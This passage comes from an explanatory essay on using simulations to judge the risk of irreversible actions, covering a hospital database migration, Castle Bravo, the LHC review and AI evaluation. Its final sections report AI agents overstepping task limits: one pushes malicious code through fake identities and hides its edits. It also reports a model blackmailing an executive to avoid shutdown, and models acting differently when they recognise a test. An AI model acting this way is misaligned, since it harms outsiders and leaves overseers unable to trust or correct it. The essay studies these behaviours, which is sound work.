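Engineers may want to replace the policy many times, and a 5% risk at each replacement would soon add up. Tangri and Calliess instead divide one risk budget among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget however many tests are run. Their full method also adds a successful test's share to the next test's. In their experiments, they aimed to keep the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy to at most 10%, including a 2.5% chance that the first policy was unsafe.

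The method was tested on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot avoiding hazards on its way to a goal, and a character crossing a frozen lake. The "real" environments were also simulations, and the training simulations were deliberately too optimistic. Across 20 runs of each task, the method met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A fourth method, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

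However, capping left an average of 80%, 92% and 98% of the weight in the three tasks, so the assumption behind the guarantee did not quite hold. The method also needed a lot of data, using about 9 million steps in the "real" environment, or roughly 9,000 full attempts, for each of the two robot tasks. "Safe" here means that average harm stays below a limit, which is too weak a standard if a single failure would be a disaster.

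The method has a more basic problem with a first irreversible action, because it requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old agent never deleted a database, there are no records of deletions to reweight, and the weight for deletion has zero in the denominator.

The calculation can even make the new agent look safer than the old one. Suppose the new agent deletes the database in 10% of cases and otherwise behaves exactly like the old agent. Every recorded action then gets a weight of 0.9, so the estimated harm is 10% lower than the old agent's and doesn't include the deletions. An engineer could tell that something was missing because the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, but couldn't tell from this how much harm it would do.

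The hospital could therefore use its cautious agent's records to approve a somewhat bolder agent for routine conversions. It couldn't use them to approve the deletion unless the cautious agent had sometimes deleted databases, in which case the deletion would no longer be a first action.

### What to assume when there are no relevant real trials

The methods above need relevant real trials to correct or weight the simulation. Without any, the decision-maker has to assume how the simulator relates to the world. Known physical laws are usually the best basis for that assumption. Engineers can predict a spacecraft's path to a planet it has never visited because gravity works there as it does here.

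Engineers can test such an assumption by predicting new measurements, especially in conditions far from those they used to build the model. They may still miss an effect they left out, as happened with Schiaparelli's violent swinging. For software, the nearest equivalent to a physical law is a property that engineers can prove from the code, for example that the deletion command cannot run until every copied file matches its original. They can test this by deliberately damaging a copy and trying to run the command.

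A manager can also assume a limit on the gap between simulation and reality. If the real failure rate is assumed to be at most 0.1 percentage points above the simulated one, a million simulated runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1003% on the real rate, and nearly all of that comes from the assumption. Chen and Weng make the same point about an earlier method of this kind by Vincent and colleagues. Its certificate is valid only if the assumed gap is right, and a more cautious guess makes the certificate wider.

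The gap can also vary with the situation. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) estimates how far a robot's next position could differ from a simple model's prediction, depending on where the robot is and what it is told to do, and designs a controller that leaves enough room for the difference. An earlier controller, which ignored random variation, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs with a small wheeled robot, while the new one hit none.

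But all 1,000 runs took place in a detailed simulator, so they measured the gap between that simulator and the simple model. The researchers hope to measure the gap between the model and reality in future work. Their guarantee also assumes that the robot's response changes smoothly, so that engineers can use tests at one point to learn about nearby points. Engineers can check this by testing closely spaced points and looking for jumps, particularly near known limits. If the hospital's real allergy field holds 2,000 characters, for example, they would try notes of 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001 characters. A single jump would disprove the assumption, but engineers could miss one that lies between the points they test.

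The remaining option is a Bayesian prior, a probability assigned before seeing the new evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends using a prior for driverless cars. Nobody develops such a car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to the confidence engineers already had. The message also accepts that testing usually assumes nothing changes along the way, and that this assumption is normally wrong.

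Suppose the hospital's experts think there is a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that ruins 1% of migrations, and a 90% chance that it has no serious fault. Before any tests, the chance that the first migration fails is 0.1%. After 300 real successes it would be about 0.005%, far below the 1% from the rule of three. This result depends heavily on the experts' initial estimate. If they had put the chance of a fault at 50%, it would be 0.047%, almost nine times higher.

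The same approach can estimate how many real trials a set of simulated runs is worth. Suppose the experts also think that one in five such faults would never appear in the mock-up, because it leaves out whatever triggers them. A million clean simulated runs rule out the other four-fifths, and the chance of failure falls from 0.1% to about 0.022%. About 160 real successes would reduce it by the same amount. A billion simulated runs would also be worth about 160 real ones, because more runs in the mock-up can't reveal the remaining faults.

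These numbers are invented, but engineers can test the most important one. They can recreate the causes of 50 faults from other hospitals' migrations in the mock-up and count how many faults appear. The experts should build the mock-up without knowing which faults will be used. If all 50 appear, then by the rule of three the mock-up could still miss up to 6% of faults like those. The first 10% is harder to check because it is a judgement about one new agent. The best available test is probably to compare the experts' earlier predictions with what happened, as the FAA does when it checks a company's estimate for a new rocket against the record of similar ones.

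## How much should irreversibility raise the bar?

Whether the hospital's agent should delete the old database depends on the chance of failure, on what the hospital would gain from a success and lose from a failure, and on whether its managers could learn more before they decide.

### A threshold for acting now

Suppose a successful deletion gains G, a failed one loses L, and the chance of failure is p. The expected value of acting is:

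(1 − p) × G − p × L

If the only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth zero, the managers should act whenever this is positive. Rearranging it gives the highest chance of failure they should accept:

p < G ÷ (G + L)

If success gains 100 and failure loses 1,000, the highest acceptable chance of failure is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.1%. At a 5% chance of failure, the expected value of acting is 95 − 50 = 45, so the rule is to go ahead. If failure lost 100,000 instead, the highest acceptable chance would be about 0.1%.

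Irreversibility affects this rule only by making L larger, since a permanent loss is worse than a repairable one. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls irreversibility in this sense "an aspect of seriousness". He also argues that people don't value some losses, such as the extinction of a species, on the same scale as money. A patient's death is surely another such loss, and putting it into L hides that patients would bear the worst of a failure while the hospital kept most of the gain.

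The rule also assumes that the managers must choose now. Usually they can wait.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 two economics papers showed why the option to wait matters. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a redwood forest that its owners could either preserve or log. If the owners preserve it this year, they can still cut it down next year, but they can't undo the cutting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. According to Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher himself, had done this.

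The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose a further check would reveal for certain whether the deletion is safe, but the check and the resulting delay would reduce the payoff by 5. In 95% of cases, the managers learn that the deletion is safe, go ahead and gain 100 before subtracting the 5. In the other 5%, they refuse and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90, twice as much as acting now.

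Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = average value of the best choice after learning − value of the best choice now

Here it is 95 − 45 = 50, before the cost of waiting. It can't be negative, because someone who learns something useless can still make the choice they would have made anyway. The 50 is the expected loss that the check prevents, 5% of 1,000. So if the check is perfect, and still worth its cost when the alternative is to do nothing, the managers should act now only if:

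p × L < cost of waiting

If waiting causes a loss of 5 and failure causes a loss of 1,000, irreversibility lowers the highest acceptable chance of failure from 9.1% to 0.5%.

If the hospital could repair a failed deletion for 20, acting now would be worth 95 − 1 = 94, slightly more than waiting. The managers could find out whether the deletion was safe by trying it, then repair the damage if it wasn't. An irreversible action does not allow this, which is a reason for caution beyond the size of the loss.

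How much waiting is worth depends on what the managers would learn and what the delay would cost:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now | 45 |
| Wait at a cost of 5 and learn the truth | 90 |
| Wait at a cost of 5 for a check that catches 80% of unsafe cases | 80 |
| The same check, if it also rejects 20% of safe cases | 61 |
| Wait at a cost of 5 and learn nothing | 40 |
| Wait at a cost of 60 and learn the truth | 35 |
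| Never act | 0 |

Even a check that caught only a tenth of the unsafe cases would be worth a cost of 5 if it raised no false alarms. But another month of runs in the same mock-up would teach the managers almost nothing, so it would be worth about 40. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about environmental decisions, where delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule for irreversible investments, which is to commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information.

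There is less evidence about how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD describes only a few estimates. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. This is a warning for the hospital, whose managers could spend weeks refining the value of waiting when they have only a vague idea of how much harm a lost allergy record would do.

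### When the calculation may be wrong

A limit of 0.5% is useful only if the managers can trust their estimate of p. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that people should be especially suspicious of very small estimates. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its own argument is sound. The full chance is:

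P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, and the total is very nearly the same. That total is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

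Simulated runs and paired trials give a bound on real failures that has the same structure, with the simulator's possible error in place of the flaw.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model may leave out something that matters. Or the underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. Verification can catch the first kind of mistake, and validation can catch the second. A wrong theory is harder to detect because every simulator in the field may share it.

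The chance that a safety report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, even though they know a life may depend on it. Neither figure measures errors in safety reports, whose writers have more time to check their work, but both make it hard to believe that only one such report in a million is wrong.

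The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Adding one in a million to a 5% chance of failure makes no practical difference. The hospital's correction could be much larger. Suppose its simulations put the chance of a ruined migration at 0.02%, but there is a 5% chance that the mock-up is seriously wrong and a 20% chance of ruin if it is. The total risk is then about 1%, twice the 0.5% limit, even though the simulated figure is one twenty-fifth of the limit.

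### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the American scientists developing the atomic bomb had to consider whether it might set fire to the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how the physicist Edward Teller took this worry to colleagues including Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that could make more of them fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world. Arthur Compton, another project leader, later called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

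Nobody could safely test whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The scientists concluded from calculations that it would not, and exploded the first bomb in July 1945. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released, compares how fast nuclear reactions would heat a mass of air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. If the air always lost energy faster than the reactions supplied it, the reaction would die out.

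Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nearly every close encounter caused a reaction and that all the energy stayed where it was released. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of less than three at the most extreme temperatures, which no planned bomb could reach. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also wrote that the argument's complexity and its lack of good experimental foundations made further work "highly desirable".

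That sentence is uncomfortable to read in a report written after the test. Waiting had some value because measurements of nitrogen would have taught the scientists something. It also had a downside because the war with Japan was still going on, though Germany had surrendered and Compton's comparison with the Nazis no longer applied. Given the stakes, the waiting rule seems to easily justify a short delay for measurements, even if the calculation was right.

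Exaggerating every uncertain number protected the physicists well against wrong numbers, but less well against a process they had not thought of. They looked for such processes, and considered the extra hydrogen in steam over a heated ocean and the products of the first reactions. But such a list can be incomplete, as weapon designers discovered eight years later.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord and colleagues use it as an example of a model that failed despite high stakes and well-understood physics. The designers had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. They had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. It also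 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The official history, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), shows that the designers had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons, which they did not expect but wanted planners to allow for. The test's organisers used the most probable yield to decide how to protect equipment and the highest possible yield to decide how to protect people. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

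They also argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because the size and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on yield. The more harmful mistake was in the fallout forecast, which did not adequately account for material falling from the stratosphere. One preliminary analysis scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada and put the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area. Bravo was almost 14,000 times as powerful, so this was a much larger extrapolation than Crater's from small pieces of debris. The planners had little confidence in that analysis, but the forecast they did use was also wrong.

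So the safety margin protected against the error it was meant for but not the other one. Adding a fixed percentage to a simulator's results can miss some of its mistakes in the same way. The hospital could allow for ten times as many conversion errors as the mock-up predicts and still lose every record because a backup was unreadable.

Waiting would have helped only if someone had used the time to study the stratosphere. The organisers had been ready a day or two earlier, when the winds were somewhat better, but they were under orders not to fire before 1 March.

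### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), people had similar fears in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island.

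The official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied on real events rather than a simulation. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for 4.5 billion years, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculated that these collisions amount to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth and a billion on the Sun, and both bodies still exist.

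The comparison is imperfect, as the review acknowledged. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, but one made in a head-on collision at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. The collisions were not a first action, but slow black holes inside the Earth might have been. The review therefore used several arguments:

- Black holes this small should decay almost at once.
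- If they were stable but had an electric charge, the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of them, with no visible effect.
- If they were stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them. Those stars have survived, so the black holes either don't form or grow too slowly to matter.

Ord and colleagues approved of this structure because each argument covers cases where the one before it fails. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But they did not think the review should settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being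 flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

This concern had a precedent. An influential analysis had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets at RHIC below two in a billion per year. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was flawed, but its conclusion was not too optimistic. This matters when estimating how likely a disaster is if a safety argument fails.

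The LHC review seems the strongest of these three cases because it relied on a very large number of natural trials and explained how the LHC differed from them. But it could have been more independent, since four of its five authors worked at CERN and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the black hole analysis it relied on. Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without harm, but for Tegmark and Bostrom's reason, this doesn't show that the decision was good.

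### When refusing is also irreversible

Critics of extra caution point out that waiting can do permanent damage too. Sunstein observes that every side of a decision may carry irreversible losses. If governments wait for better climate science, greenhouse gases build up for centuries, but if governments act early, they can't recover money spent on the wrong equipment.

This is a good objection to treating irreversibility as decisive, but the waiting calculation can account for it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hospital's old server fails during the check and destroys the records, at the same loss of 1,000. Waiting is then worth about 79 instead of 90, which is still better than acting now. If the chance is above about 4%, the managers should act immediately. Better still, they could copy the old server first, which would reduce the risk of both waiting and acting.

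A related objection concerns the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. He quotes the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, under which people must take precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity must prove it is safe. At the hospital, the strong version would rule out a migration by the agent, a migration by people and continued use of an unsupported server.

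The objection succeeds against the strong version but is much weaker against the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says only that uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The waiting rule is even more modest, since it recommends caution only when the likely benefit of learning outweighs the harm from delay.

Ord and colleagues say the argument from mistaken calculations doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A deletion command, however, can obviously destroy records, and leaving the database alone doesn't carry the same risk.

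### How likely is the argument to be wrong?

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a safety argument is to be flawed, or how great the danger would be if it were. Ord and colleagues admit this, especially about the danger. A sceptic could say they have replaced a careful calculation with two guesses.

One reply is that rough guesses can be enough. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the method is right, and a 90% chance that the report's figure should be taken at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion rises to about one in ten million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers another reply, that decision-makers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before it exploded in 1986 had no large set of trials either. A manager who ignores the chance of a flaw rather than estimating it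 is in effect treating it as zero.

These replies show that the chance of a flaw matters, but they leave people a lot of room to choose numbers that give the answer they want. It helps to ask what risk people would have assumed before they had the argument, since they would return to roughly that estimate if the argument proved worthless. For the hospital, a crude estimate could come from other migrations and the record of agents on live databases, but there was hardly any basis for estimating the risk of a black hole at the LHC.

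The hospital can also reduce its dependence on either guess. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and build separate models, and having a "red" team look for danger while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment. This helps only if the second team starts from different assumptions. Otherwise, the chance that both teams are wrong may be close to the chance that one is.

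## Do AI agents behave in simulated settings as they do in real ones?

Even if two separate teams check the hospital's plan, both may assume the agent will treat real patients' records as it treated the invented ones. That assumption may be wrong because an AI agent, unlike a crash dummy or a rocket, can act differently when the text it reads suggests its surroundings are fake.

### What engineers can copy and what they can't

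Engineers can simulate a digital system much more faithfully than a physical environment such as Mars, because they can copy a program and its data exactly and run them on the same kind of machine. If the hospital's new database cuts off allergy notes after 2,000 characters, an exact copy will too, even if nobody knows about the limit. A full copy could therefore bring the sim-to-real gap close to zero when converting records. The hospital's mock-up loses much of this advantage because it only imitates the two systems and uses invented patients.

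Even a perfect copy of the hospital's systems leaves out the software at the pharmacy that receives its prescriptions, which the hospital doesn't own. Engineers also can't copy the nurse who notices a strange dose, or the doctor who keeps typing in the old system halfway through the migration. Some effects, such as a missed colonoscopy three years later, take longer to appear than any test lasts.

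Full copies are often too slow or expensive to make, so engineers also use cheaper methods:

| Method | What stays real | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a software system | The code and the data | Other people, outside services, later consequences |
| Mock tools, which return made-up answers | The agent's choice of tools | Whether the real tool would work, and what it would change |
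| Tools imitated by a language model | The agent's choice of tools | Any guarantee that the answers match a real system |
| Replayed records of real use | The requests people made | How people would have reacted to a different reply |

The Brazilian bank Nubank uses mock tools and simulated customers to test its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that deals with card deliveries. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, chance alone would produce a correlation that high about one time in eight.

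The simulated customers also wrote too much. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. The simulator was still useful for choosing what to try next. In a live trial, an agent the bank developed with the simulator's help raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. Two of the paper's authors work for the simulator's maker, but the live trial is good evidence regardless of who ran it.

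Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that mock tools leave delays, lasting changes and side effects untested. A bank choosing between chatbots can tolerate this gap, but it would cover most of what the hospital needs to know before its deletion, because a mock tool that returns "database deleted" shows only that the agent issued the command.

Writing a mock version of every tool takes time, so ToolEmu (2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to simulate the tools' responses instead. It simulated 311 tools, including ones for email and banking, in 144 test cases. People who checked the failures judged that about 69% of them could really have happened. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, still uses this method, simulating whole internet services with a program called Petri.

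### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents real internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

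In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

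Some of the agents' instructions contained a mistake that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because Mythos 5 also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had explicitly told it to leave real people alone, because AISI thought this was unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

The test combined a simulated network with the real internet, so the agent had to work out which parts were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in four cases where its models gained access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A model that assumes every hacking exercise is a simulation will do real damage in the few cases where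 it is wrong.

### What changed when the model was told the target was real

AISI later replayed the worst run with a language model imitating the internet, so that nothing could reach a real person (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

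With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when questioned, that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a big improvement, but with only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Such orders may work better in an agent's main instructions, where they normally appear.

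Questioning an agent is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work. The hospital's managers would learn little by asking their agent whether it would delete a database that has no working backup.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out because it recognised the simulation too often.

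Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it favoured conclusions that let it carry on. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI character because the project contained a settings file for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had come from honest confusion, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training rewards finishing the task, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

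These replays are also limited because the model was told that a simulated person was real, and it could have realized that this was false. But Mythos 5 had already attacked the real maintainer, so for this one action the simulated results match a real one.

### Did the newer models improve, or recognise the test?

The institute also wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a hacking challenge and could attack an outsider to get further. Again, a language model simulated everything:

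| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tools' answers were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

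Mythos 5's 60% in simulation is much higher than the 21% of real runs in which it did anything out of bounds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because every simulated scenario began after several failed attempts, when an agent seems most likely to try something it shouldn't.

The zeros also need different interpretations, because the models gave different reasons for not attacking. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, so the model might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

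Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also flagged the scenario as a possible test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's separate investigation of the incident also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model it tested, but that Anthropic disagrees with the institute about why the newer models did better.

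More runs of the same scenarios won't settle this, because the newer models would keep recognising them. The institute's caution seems right until someone builds a version the models don't recognise. Until then, anyone deciding whether to trust a newer model with an irreversible action should treat its low score as weak evidence.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. It usually stated that its tools' answers were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. The institute points out that the attacks still broke the limits of the task. That matters because a model can be wrong about whether its target is simulated. Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated when it attacked a real person.

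### How often do models recognise a test?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

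A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily mention it while working. In the same study, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in a test of its behaviour in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned such a test while working on AISI's 100 scenarios, but when asked afterwards what the scenarios were for, it said they were tests of its behaviour 45% of the time.

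Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones. In each model it scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use that information.

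The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Beam's developers compare how often the model mentions testing in safety tests and in real use. A much higher rate in the tests suggests that the tests look artificial, but similar rates prove little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a frontier model that mentioned testing so often that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on it.

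A simulation that is realistic enough for one model may not be for the next. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported that four models performed close to chance at telling the institute's simulated coding work from real use. By September the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra, which usually recognised its simulated hacking challenges as simulations. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a simulator validated against an older model needs to be checked again with a newer one.

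### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment. Researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

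The difference is striking, but it doesn't prove that the model's conclusion about whether the situation was real caused its behaviour. The model reached that conclusion itself in each run, so the runs weren't randomly assigned to "real" and "test". Cautious reasoning early in a run might have led the model both to suspect a test and to refrain from blackmail. Anthropic has since pointed to a real case somewhat like the fictional one. After a volunteer maintainer of a charting library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind.

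Experiments that directly change models' awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause, and their results are mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took more covert actions when researchers removed reasoning about being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers of several open models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal sense of being tested and found effects that differed between models in size and direction.

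A simulation's error is hard to correct when its direction is unknown. Engineers can tighten the limit for an aircraft seat if they know their simulation underestimates the load, but with an AI agent they may not know whether to adjust the failure rate up or down. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing it does will have consequences.

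Suppose the agent recognised the mock-up in 95% of the hospital's thousand clean runs and was careful for that reason. Only about 50 runs would then show how it acts when it doesn't think it is being tested. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 6%, rather than the 0.3% given by the full thousand. The engineers also couldn't pick out those 50 runs, because the agent might recognise a test without mentioning it.

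### Tests built from real use

One way to make a test look real is to build it from real requests. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The researchers used the proportion of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

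These replays looked much more like real use to the model. On all three of the researchers' measures, the model's rate of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real conversations.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where they could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

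For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers also tried simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and the replays were no more accurate on average. They beat this simpler forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They did better among the 11 kinds whose rate really changed, beating it for 8 of them. Forecasts matter most in those cases, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

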